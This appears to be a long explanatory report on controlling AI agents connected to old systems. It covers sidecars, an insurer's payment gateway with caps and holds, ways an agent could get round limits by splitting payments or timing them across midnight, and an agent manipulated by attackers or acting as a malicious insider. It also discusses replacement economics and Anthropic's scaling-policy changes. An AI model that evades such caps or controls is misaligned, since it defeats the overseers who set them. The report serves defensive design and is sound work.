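Most current designs for agents focus on checking each action before it happens. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi et al., 2026) proposes pairing each agent with a *sidecar*, a separate program that intercepts whatever the agent tries to send, including tool calls, file requests and messages to other agents. The sidecar can allow the action, remove sensitive parts of it, refuse it or refer it to a person. Its rules come from a central service that the agent cannot reach. The paper keeps the sidecar separate because an agent manipulated by an attacker cannot be trusted to enforce rules on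 itself.

The sidecar makes two kinds of check. Fixed rules settle simple questions, such as whether an agent may use a particular tool at all. A second component handles questions that depend on context, using the task, the data and the agent's recent actions. A fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved company, but it can't easily detect whether the agent is sending an approved company more medical detail than the company needs. The contextual check can assess this, but an attacker may be able to mislead it through the information the agent supplies. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that the sidecar loses control of data once the data leaves the organization. They offer a design for others to develop and report no tests of it.

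Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, at least for fixed rules. Tallam built the decision-making core of a similar system, and it reached each decision in a few millionths of a second. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with a live agent, so the result shows that checking every action takes little time, but not how much harm the checks would prevent.

More practical advice comes from the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where scientists already use agents to help run instruments. A wrong command from an agent could damage equipment or hurt someone. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise laboratories to treat an agent as a fallible operator and never as the safety system. They recommend setting limits on how far and how fast a motor may move in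 the equipment's own control software wherever possible, because the agent may misread a written instruction. The existing machine protection and the human operator's override should "remain authoritative", meaning that no request from the agent can overrule them.

For older control systems, Du and colleagues recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the instruments. By default, the agent can read a chosen list of values but cannot change them. Staff then open only the channels each job needs. The restriction holds even if somebody rewrites the agent's software, because the gateway runs outside that software. The gateway can also log and rate-limit the agent's traffic separately from everyone else's.

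Du and colleagues acknowledge a gap in one of the facility's own tools. The tool sends an agent's commands through a queue that runs one operation at a time, so the queue refuses a command to move a motor while a scan is in progress. This protection covers only commands that go through the queue, so it cannot detect an operator moving the motor by hand or another program controlling the equipment directly. The tool also has no step for human approval, because its designers left that to the software that runs the agent. If a laboratory connects the tool to agent software without such a step, the agent can move equipment with no review, even though each component works as its designers intended.

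The card industry has reached similar conclusions about agents. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* call for separate credentials, logging and an easy way to disable an AI system. They also recommend holding a named person responsible for the system's actions and planning in case it behaves like a malicious insider. The council suggests limiting how much and how often an agent can spend. The principles are guidance and add no new requirements, but an AI system must still meet every existing requirement that applies to it.

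### A gateway for the insurer

The insurer can build a workable substitute from these parts by putting a gateway between the mainframe and the people and programs that use it. The insurer then changes the shared account's password and stores the new one only in the gateway. Clerks and the agent sign in to the gateway under separate names, and the gateway passes their work to the mainframe through the shared account. The mainframe still has one user, but the gateway logs who made each request.

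The agent may perform four types of transaction: look up a policy, look up a claim, record a decision and enter a payment. The gateway blocks any payment above £500 and any payment that would take the agent's daily total above £20,000. It holds each remaining payment for 24 hours before sending it to the mainframe. Clerks still handle the larger claims.

Without the gateway, suppose the agent misreads a policy clause and enters 10,000 payments of £2,000 in one day. The overnight run sends them all:

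10,000 × £2,000 = £20 million

With the gateway in place, every one of those payments fails because it exceeds £500. If the agent asks for £500 each time instead, it reaches the daily limit after 40 payments:

40 × £500 = £20,000

The largest possible loss in a day is now a thousandth of what it was, and there is no loss if somebody notices the error while the payments are still on hold. If staff discover at four in the afternoon that the agent has been wrong since morning, they can cancel its payments and let the clerks' payments go out that night as usual.

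The daily limit restricts the speed of a loss and not its total. If an error continues for *T* days before anyone notices, the payments from the last day are still on hold, and the most the insurer can lose is:

£20,000 × (*T* − 1)

An error that staff find after 30 days could therefore cost £580,000, and it would take 1,001 days to lose the original £20 million. The gateway gives the insurer time to find mistakes, but staff still have to look for them. Checking a sample of held payments every day would help more than setting a lower limit that nobody monitors.

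Small details of the rules matter too. If the daily total resets at midnight, an agent could request £20,000 just before midnight and another £20,000 just after, so the limit should cover any 24-hour period. An agent could also get around the £500 limit by paying a £2,000 claim in four parts, although the daily limit would still apply. Applying the £500 limit to the total paid on each claim would prevent this.

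This protection makes the agent less useful to the insurer, and honest claimants wait an extra day for their money. The limits allow 40 payments a day at £500 each, which is what a single clerk might enter. The agent could pay more claims if they were smaller, and it could still read files and prepare decisions at full speed. But a company that hoped to automate thousands of payments a day would be disappointed, and its managers would soon want to raise the limits. Each increase raises the worst-case loss in proportion, so they should have evidence about the agent's error rate before they agree to one.

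### How the gateway scores

PCI DSS does not cover claim payments made without cards, but its criteria are a good test of the design.

The insurer's constraint is real, because the mainframe can hold only one account, but it is less clearly *legitimate*. The hotel with the old booking system has to take card payments to stay in business, whereas the insurer could have clerks continue to pay claims. The council does not accept convenience as a constraint, and a strict assessor might call wanting an agent a convenience. The insurer's best reply is that it has a business need, such as a backlog it cannot hire enough clerks to clear, and it should have figures to support that.

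The gateway meets most of the *intent and rigour* of the missing controls. Staff can see who did what through it and can remove one user without affecting the rest. The mainframe's own records still show one name for all users, so the insurer needs a transaction number that links each mainframe entry to the gateway's log. Without that number, an investigator would have to match the two by time and amount, which could be impossible on a busy day.

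Whether the gateway provides a *similar level of defence* depends on the threat. Against an agent that makes honest mistakes, the gateway may be better than the ideal control. A separate mainframe account with a clerk's ordinary rights would have identified the agent but still allowed it to pay out £20 million. The gateway is weaker against a skilled intruder, because the mainframe still accepts changes from anyone who has the shared password or can write to its database.

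The caps and the hold go *above and beyond* existing duties only if the insurer did not already have to apply them. If company policy requires a supervisor to review every payment over £1,000, that review cannot compensate for letting an agent make payments. Keeping the password secret cannot compensate for it either, because the insurer should already be doing that.

Measured by the worst day, the *additional risk* has fallen sharply, but the gateway creates new risks. It holds the most valuable password in the company, and whoever administers it can change the limits. If it breaks down, nobody can pay claims. The insurer could keep a separate connection to the mainframe for emergencies, but that could also be used to bypass the gateway. A backup gateway with the same rules would be safer.

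The hardest condition to judge in advance is whether the gateway will keep working. Someone may raise the caps after a storm brings in thousands of claims and forget to lower them afterward. A contractor may connect a new program directly to the database. The worksheet should therefore state, under its maintenance heading, who may change the rules, who checks them and how often. The insurer also cannot use the gateway to excuse any months when it ran the agent without one.

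The engineers who built the gateway should not approve it. An independent assessor should try to reach the mainframe without using the gateway, because everything else depends on the gateway being the only way in.

### The risk that remains

That assessor would probably succeed. Changing the shared password may not close the other routes into the mainframe, such as the software that writes directly to its database. The caps do not apply to any of these routes, so the worst case for a single night would again be £20 million.

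The insurer can reduce this risk without finding every route by running the agent on a separate part of the network where it can reach only the gateway. A forgotten connection between the database and an accounting program then matters much less, because the agent would first have to break into the accounting program's computer. The separation would not protect the mainframe from other intruders, but they were a threat before the insurer added the agent.

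Even a small chance of a bypass can outweigh the losses that the gateway allows. If the chance of a bypass leading to the £20 million night is one in a thousand each year, the average cost is £20,000 a year, the same as one worst day under the caps. The insurer has no good way to estimate that chance, but the comparison suggests that once the caps are in place, extra money is better spent on looking for other routes around the gateway than on lowering the caps from £20,000 to £10,000.

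The gateway also lets some harm through even when it works as designed. If the agent approves a £400 claim because of a forged letter, the payment may be held for 24 hours without a reviewer having any reason to open the file. Fraudsters who learn the gateway's limits could keep their claims just below them.

The caps also do not protect claimants from wrong refusals. The agent is allowed to record decisions, so if it misread a policy, it could reject hundreds of valid claims in an afternoon. Refusals pay out nothing, so the insurer would see only a low total for the day. To prevent this, the insurer could let the agent approve small claims but send every proposed refusal to a clerk. The agent is also allowed to look up files, so it could gather far more personal information than its work requires. A limit on lookups would help, as would a rule that the agent may open only the claims assigned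 to it.

Someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, which security specialists call the *residual risk*. In the process Stouffer and colleagues describe, a manager explicitly accepts this risk before a system goes into operation. The PCI Security Standards Council advises against giving an AI system any role that requires formally accepting responsibility, so the insurer should not delegate this decision to the agent. Before signing, the manager should see the £20,000 figure, a list of the known routes around the gateway, the date someone last searched for others, and the number of valid claims the agent has wrongly refused.

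## The case for replacing the old system first

The manager who accepts the gateway's residual risk this year will face the same decision next year. By then the insurer will have paid people to maintain the gateway, check held payments and search for new routes around it, and the mainframe will still have one account, no log and no undo. Supporters of replacement would put that money towards a new system with separate accounts, a log and an undo function, and connect the agent only once it works.

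### Technical debt

Programmers call the extra work that a quick or outdated design causes later *technical debt*. The comparison comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short account of building software for managers of short-term investments. The team began with a working prototype and kept extending it, rewriting the older parts many times. Cunningham compared shipping first-attempt code to borrowing money, which speeds up the work and does little harm "so long as it is paid back promptly with a rewrite". Until then, the interest is the time the team spends on code that is not quite right. Enough debt can bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill.

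Later writers called the cost of the rewrite the *principal*. An owner who adds a compensating control, such as the insurer's gateway, keeps paying interest instead of repaying the principal once.

Cunningham preferred borrowing a little and repaying it quickly to working out a whole program in detail before writing any of it. The people who gave the insurer's mainframe a single account trusted the clerks who used it, and separate accounts would have cost money for little benefit. By Cunningham's standard, the single account may have been a sensible loan, but nobody repaid it.

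Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, extended the idea to software that learns from data. They drew on experience at Google, where teams could build a useful prediction system quickly but then face massive maintenance costs. Much of this debt is in the links between a model, its data and the programs around it, rather than in the code. One risk factor is entanglement. A model combines its inputs, so changing one can alter the effect of all the others, and engineers cannot repair one part in isolation. Another is undeclared consumers, programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. If the insurer's fraud team builds a report on the agent's claim decisions without telling the agent's owner, a later change to the agent could break the report. An insurer that adds an agent to its mainframe therefore takes on these problems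 in addition to the mainframe's existing debt.

Missing oversight counts as interest because the insurer pays for it every year, in three ways:

- *Upkeep.* The insurer needs scarce specialists to run a system that few people still understand.
- *Substitutes.* It has to staff and maintain the gateway, the backup gateway and the daily checks.
- *Expected losses.* Some harm will get past the substitutes. Its average yearly cost is the chance of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage.

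Upkeep and substitutes produce regular bills, but losses come rarely and all at once, so an owner who looks at last year's spending will usually underestimate the cost of the debt. The debt metaphor is misleading here, because a lender states the interest rate in advance, while nobody can tell the insurer its chance of losing £20 million in one night.

How the owner uses the system also matters. A shared account does little harm while clerks enter the payments. Connecting an agent makes the missing log and limits far more harmful, although nothing in the mainframe has changed. Similar problems can build up in new systems too, as they did in AI laboratories' recent research systems, and Anthropic ended up rebuilding its training environments.

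### What public auditors found

Governments publish more about their old systems than companies do. The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology. Agencies typically report spending about 80% of that on running and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Replacing the old systems would not eliminate all of this spending, because new systems also cost money to run.

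GAO scored 69 systems, and the eleven it judged most in need of modernization are better evidence. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have hardware or software that no supplier supports, and seven run with known security vulnerabilities. At the Environmental Protection Agency, a 51-year-old system has hardware vulnerabilities that staff cannot fix without modernizing it, so the agency can only replace the system, protect it from outside or accept the risk.

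Agencies had complete modernization plans for three of the eleven systems. Six plans lacked something basic, such as a description of the work or a decision about what would happen to the old system. The other two systems, including a 60-year-old one at the Department of Defense, had no plan. Modernization work was already under way on seven of the eight systems without a complete plan. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026 would require agencies to list every legacy system and write five-year plans for them, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026). Under the bill's text, agencies would also report each system's annual cost, where known, and the date they expect to update or retire it.

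Britain has a similar problem and weaker records. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that 28% of central government systems are legacy. The share ranged from 10% to 60% between organizations, and about 15% of those surveyed could not estimate theirs. The trend is also unclear, because the review reports in its summary that the share rose from 26% in 2023, but later that the number of legacy systems rose *by* 26%.

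The department reported that maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one, citing the tax authority's contracts for programs in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Some large bodies, including NHS England, spend 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep, compared with 67% to 70% in heavily regulated private industries.

Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). They rated 63 of them red, meaning that serious problems are both likely and damaging. Departments had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228 systems (53%). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that 28% of red-rated systems lacked repair funding. The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that the most dangerous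 systems get money first. But half of the department's survey respondents said that budgets for repairing old systems frequently went to something else. The driver licensing agency, for example, had to move funds to changes in electric vehicle policy.

The National Audit Office also found a gap in oversight. In 2023 the British government began using GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers check how well departments protect their most important systems. The officials in charge left out legacy systems because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. As a result, the systems least able to support controls were not reviewed, and the centre of government had no detailed picture of whether departments had isolated them or tested them for weaknesses. An insurer could easily make the same mistake by auditing its new gateway every year but never the mainframe behind it.

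The Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems* promised fuller data on legacy technology for June 2026, then moved the date to the autumn because the team responsible had not been fully in place. According to TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology*, the think tank Re:State reported that nearly a quarter of 319 assessed systems had red ratings. The number of systems rose from 228 to 319, perhaps partly because departments are counting more carefully.

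These audits show that the debt is large and that owners are slow to reduce it, but not that replacement is a good investment, because a failed replacement can cost more than keeping an expensive old system.

### Does waiting make the work more expensive?

People who want to replace a system immediately often say that the job will cost far more later. Their usual evidence is a chart by the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and popularized it in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm combined figures from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold between the requirements stage and the end of development. On small projects, it rose much less.

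The explanation is plausible, because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, and then to wrong tests and manuals, all of which somebody has to redo. But Boehm later qualified the rule in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001), which says that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive, and that the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. It adds that good design can reduce the ratio considerably even in large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, separate modules.

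Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind the rule and found little. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. One later paper listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book had real project data behind it, and four of the others were invented examples. Menzies and colleagues also found other reports of steep increases, from companies such as Nortel, but could no longer obtain the underlying data.

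They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their time by the minute and recorded when each error entered and left the product. The researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of errors it dealt with, so their figures include the time spent finding errors as well as fixing them.

| Where the error began | Median time to fix early | Median time to fix late |
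|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes, at requirements review | 24 minutes, at system test |
| Design | 11 minutes, at design review | 14 minutes, at acceptance test |
| Code | 10 minutes, at code review | 16 minutes, at acceptance test |

Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest increase was for errors made in planning, which took three times as long to fix in the first tests of the code as in a requirements review. The hardest cases did not follow Boehm's curve either. At the 90th percentile, the time to fix requirements errors rose from 42 minutes to 126.

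This is good evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about a mainframe. The median project lasted about two months and had a team of six. The records also stop before delivery, while Boehm and Basili's hundredfold figure is for fixes made after delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older charts already showed huge increases before delivery, so some sign of the effect should have appeared, which is a fair point about ordinary errors. However, all the teams used a method that emphasizes early review, so they may be unusually good at keeping an error from spreading. Two of the researchers also worked for the institute that developed the method.

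None of this research measured the cost of adding a missing account system to a program that has run for decades. That cost probably depends less on the program's age than on how much other software relies on its old design. Each new program that signs in through the insurer's shared account will have to be changed when the accounts are separated. The insurer could stop most of that growth now by forbidding new direct connections. It would still lose a few people each year who understand the mainframe, but it would no longer need to rush a replacement for fear that the cost would soon multiply.

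### What a replacement has to be worth

The case for replacement depends heavily on the chance of success, as an invented example shows. Suppose the mainframe costs £3 million a year to maintain and a modern system would cost £1 million, in line with the British estimate that old systems cost three to four times as much. Replacing the mainframe would cost £12 million, all paid at the start, and save £2 million a year for ten years.

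The savings add up to £20 million, but most of them arrive years from now, and money the insurer has today could earn interest in the meantime. At 8% interest, £1 received in a year is worth about 93p today. Ten yearly savings of £2 million are therefore worth:

£2 million × (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ £13.42 million

If the project is certain to succeed, the insurer gains about £1.4 million. If the project fails, it loses the £12 million and saves nothing. With a chance of success *p*, the average result is:

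*p* × £13.42 million − £12 million

This is zero when *p* is 12 ÷ 13.42, or about 89%.

| Chance of success | Average result |
|---|---|
| 100% | Gain of £1.4 million |
| 89% | About zero |
| 70% | Loss of £2.6 million |
| 50% | Loss of £5.3 million |

A successful project can lose money too. If the savings start two years late, they are worth only £11.5 million today, which is less than the project cost. A 12% overrun would also remove the gain.

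The insurer can justify starting the project at a lower chance of success if it finds out sooner whether the project will fail. Suppose it first spends £2 million moving only its travel claims to the new system, and spends the other £10 million only if that works. If the trial reliably predicts the outcome, a failure costs £2 million instead of £12 million. The average result becomes *p* × (£13.42 million − £10 million) − £2 million, so the project is worth starting if the chance of success is above about 58%.

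The calculation so far leaves out the value of better oversight. If the chance of success is 70% and there is no trial stage, the insurer needs a yearly saving of about £2.55 million to break even. Better oversight would have to be worth the missing £550,000 a year. The £20 million night would cost that much on average if it had a 2.8% chance of happening each year, or about one in 36. At the one-in-a-thousand chance used to assess the gateway, it barely affects the decision. A larger benefit might come from letting the agent do more work, since separate accounts and working limits could justify raising the cap of 40 payments a day.

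A real case shows how uncertain the price can be. The US tax authority's main file of business taxpayers dates from 1965 and costs $332 million a year to operate, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. The tax authority's first estimate of the modernization cost in 2024 was $549 million, and an independent assessment put it at $1.25 billion. If, as for the insurer, a new system saved two-thirds of the running cost for ten years, the savings would be worth about $1.49 billion at 8% interest. The project would then be worthwhile if its chance of success were at least 37% at the lower price, or at least 84% at the higher one.

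### How often replacements fail

Large public replacements do not come close to an 89% success rate. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025) gives several examples. An attempt to replace the voice system that air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots failed in 2018, and the aviation authority expects to finish its next attempt in 2035. The Department of Veterans Affairs failed three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system. It paused a fourth attempt in 2023 after doctors and other users complained about the first sites. That attempt has since resumed, and in September 2026 GAO testified to Congress on how to sustain a faster rollout (*VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*).

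A new system can also work badly after it goes live. When the Department of Education introduced a new application form for student aid in 2023, errors affected about 30% of the forms. An insurer with a similar error rate would have paid £12 million for a system that made wrong decisions on nearly a third of its claims.

Auditors tend to write about projects in trouble, so these cases could exaggerate the risk. Less selective figures are still discouraging. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing only three of the ten critical systems GAO identified in 2019. In Britain, 9% of major government technology programmes were rated green, meaning success was highly likely. Programmes with lower ratings can still succeed, but few of their managers could honestly claim an 89% chance of success.

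GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) covers 68 projects that received about $1.03 billion from a special US fund. Twenty-four were expected to save a combined $1.06 billion. They had saved only $13.5 million by June 2025, but nearly all the savings were due in 2027 or later. The completed projects are more informative. Six of them were expected to save money, and four of those had missed their targets or were on course to miss them. The reasons officials gave included dropped features and higher migration costs than planned. Another seven projects were cancelled. Six is a small number, and a project that saves less than expected may still be worth having, but the insurer's margin of £1.4 million leaves little room for a shortfall in savings.

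The owner's forecast also deserves some suspicion. GAO's *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, concludes that selected agencies did not fully consider the risks when they rated their technology investments. A manager who wants a new system has an obvious reason to overstate its chance of success, for example by putting it at 90%.

Given this record, the most sensible approach is to replace a system in pieces. The insurer's gateway would help, because the clerks and the agent already send all their work through it. Once travel claims have moved, the gateway can send those requests to the new system and everything else to the mainframe. If the new system makes mistakes, staff can send travel claims back to the mainframe while engineers repair it, provided they have kept the two systems' records in sync. Money spent on the gateway then pays for part of the replacement as well as for interest.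 The drawback is that the insurer has to run and secure two systems, possibly for years.

### What AI does to the cost

AI is reducing the work needed to understand and rewrite old code. Ziftci and colleagues described a modest but well-measured case at Google in 2025. Three developers used a language model to help change the format of identification numbers across the company's code. Over a year, the model generated about three-quarters of the code changes in 39 migrations, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long. Morgan Stanley said in the same year that an internal tool had processed nine million lines of old code and saved its programmers 280,000 hours. The tool turns old programs into plain-English descriptions, from which programmers write new ones. The bank's estimate of time saved does not show how many systems were replaced.

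In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could compile the Linux operating system, and the AI use cost about $20,000. The agents were writing a new program, not translating an old one, but their method is useful for replacements. They had extensive tests and could compare their results with those of an existing compiler. The insurer could use its mainframe in a similar way, by running ten years of past claims through the old and new systems and examining every case in which the payments differ. Models have improved a great deal since these examples, so they probably understate what AI can now do.

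But writing code is only part of the cost. The insurer also has to move its data, retrain its staff and decide which of the mainframe's odd rules are mistakes and which are promises to customers. Suppose writing code accounts for £4 million of the £12 million and AI removes three-quarters of that. The total falls to £9 million, and the break-even chance of success falls from 89% to 67%. That is a large improvement, but many public projects have less than a 67% chance of success. The same tools would also make the mainframe cheaper to maintain, which would reduce the savings from replacing it.

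A translation can also copy the old system too closely. If AI converts the insurer's programs from COBOL to a modern language line by line, the new programs will still have one shared account, no log and no undo. Something similar has happened with cloud computing. Most British central government organizations have moved much of their technology to rented servers, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that most of the moves reproduced the old systems with minimal re-engineering. Replacement fixes the lack of oversight only if somebody designs the missing features into the new system.

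### What AI does to the danger

AI also makes it cheaper to find flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

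The OpenBSD flaw complicates the lesson from Android that code becomes safer with age. Old code is safe only against the kinds of search already tried on it, and a cheaper, more thorough search can find errors that people missed for decades.

Faster discovery of flaws mostly helps software with active maintainers, who can run the same search and publish a fix. It does not help the owner of a system that nobody can patch. Each newly found flaw in the Environmental Protection Agency's hardware would remain until the agency replaced the hardware. The insurer's situation is between these two. Outsiders cannot easily study the programs that its staff wrote and never published, but they can study the commercial operating system and database those programs run on.

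AI therefore lowers the principal and raises the interest, and both changes favour replacement. But a falling price is also a reason to wait. If the insurer replaces its mainframe now and is certain to succeed, it gains £1.4 million. If it waits a year and the price drops from £12 million to £9 million, the gain is (£13.42 million − £9 million) ÷ 1.08, or about £4.1 million in today's money. Waiting is therefore better if the expected loss from the extra year of risk is less than the £2.7 million difference. With £20 million at stake in one night, the chance of losing it would have to exceed about 13% a year for waiting to be the worse choice. An insurer that believed its risk was so high could disconnect the agent, which is quicker and cheaper than replacing the mainframe.

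## The case for holding back the AI until the controls work

The most cautious response to a missing control is to keep the agent disconnected until the control works, even though a gateway takes months to build and test and a new mainframe takes years. The insurer can do this easily because its clerks still know how to pay claims. While it waits, its risk stays at the level it has accepted for decades, and no manager has to guess the chance of losing £20 million in a night.

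Waiting is easiest before the agent starts work, when the insurer gives up only the savings it hoped for. A year later, the insurer may have let half its clerks go, and switching the agent off would leave claims unpaid. The hold also needs an end condition, or it will last until a manager loses patience. The insurer could decide in advance to connect the agent once an independent assessor has tried and failed to get around the gateway, and staff have rehearsed cancelling a day's payments.

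Companies that develop AI can also hold back, by postponing a more capable model while their safeguards catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on preventing harm can keep up, a less strict approach than Anthropic had once promised.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*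 (2024) introduced a more flexible second version and restated Anthropic's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to turn on stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

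But even the first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards and press the US government to regulate if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

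### The security that the next level required

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, was one of the hardest safeguards to add. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough resources for one attack |
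|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking unit on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

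Some of RAND's measures are simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people handle them. Others affect the building and its machines. For the strongest protection, RAND recommended completely isolated networks for training and research and physical limits on how fast data can leave a network that holds weights.

A limit on outgoing data is hard to add to a working data center. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and the network can send out 10 gigabytes per second. An intruder could copy the weights in 100 seconds. A limit of 200 kilobytes per second would stretch the theft to about 58 days, giving the security team time to notice. But if each customer receives 200 bytes of text per second, that limit allows only 1,000 customers at once. A data center serving a million customers at once needs a limit 1,000 times higher, which would let an intruder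 copy the weights in about 83 minutes.

The developer could divide its machines into 1,000 isolated groups, each with its own slow connection. But it would have to rewire a building already in use and then guard 1,000 copies of the weights. Research would also be much slower, because researchers often move whole models and large data sets between machines.

Another measure, confidential computing, keeps weights encrypted in memory while a chip uses them. The chip must be built to do this, so a software update cannot add it to older hardware. A developer that rents its machines also needs the data center's owner to cooperate. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach Level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

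### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept existing protections in its own plans. It made security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" an industry recommendation for models that could help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

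Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint may achieve little unless others show it too. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

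The old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling out that it had with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. A supporter of the new policy can see that incentive distorting the company's judgement here, while a critic can reply that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was about to matter, and both could be right.

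Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive about it. They write that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a published report admitting high risk will not get the same reaction if the company carries on. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They also value two new documents that Anthropic must publish: a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its staff use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets the goals and largely grades itself.

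An early result suggests that public goals can still motivate work. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished this work in October 2026. But Anthropic had chosen the goal partly because it seemed achievable, so the result is weak evidence of whether a public goal would lead a company to rebuild a data center.

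Anthropic has changed the policy four more times since February. On December 2, 2026, it still listed version 3.4, in force since July 8, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps Security Level 4 as a recommendation and commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs.

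Neither commitment covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that worried Anthropic. For other cases, the company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It also expects to know too little about its competitors, in many cases, to tell whether a commitment applies.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 just before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. The center's announcement specifically cited the dropped commitments to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

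Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair. "Weakened" is accurate for future safeguards, although the company did not lower existing ones. Mowshowitz's more precise complaint, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that many people relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise, for example, would get little comfort from an escape clause in a footnote. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome, so a dependable hold has to be required by law.

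### Two ways to write the rule into law

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that still lacks these safeguards.

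The exception is a waiver, which an agency's chief AI officer can grant for a particular system if meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must base the decision on a written risk assessment, track the waiver and report it to the Office of Management and Budget. A waiver is easier to justify than a compensating control under the payment card rules, because the agency doesn't have to provide a substitute of similar strength.

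An earlier memo set a deadline of December 2024 and allowed extensions of up to a year. The government's 2024 inventory listed about 350 uses of AI that could affect rights or safety, and more than half of them, about 200, had extensions. Waivers under M-25-21 are harder to count because the details are spread across individual agencies' disclosures.

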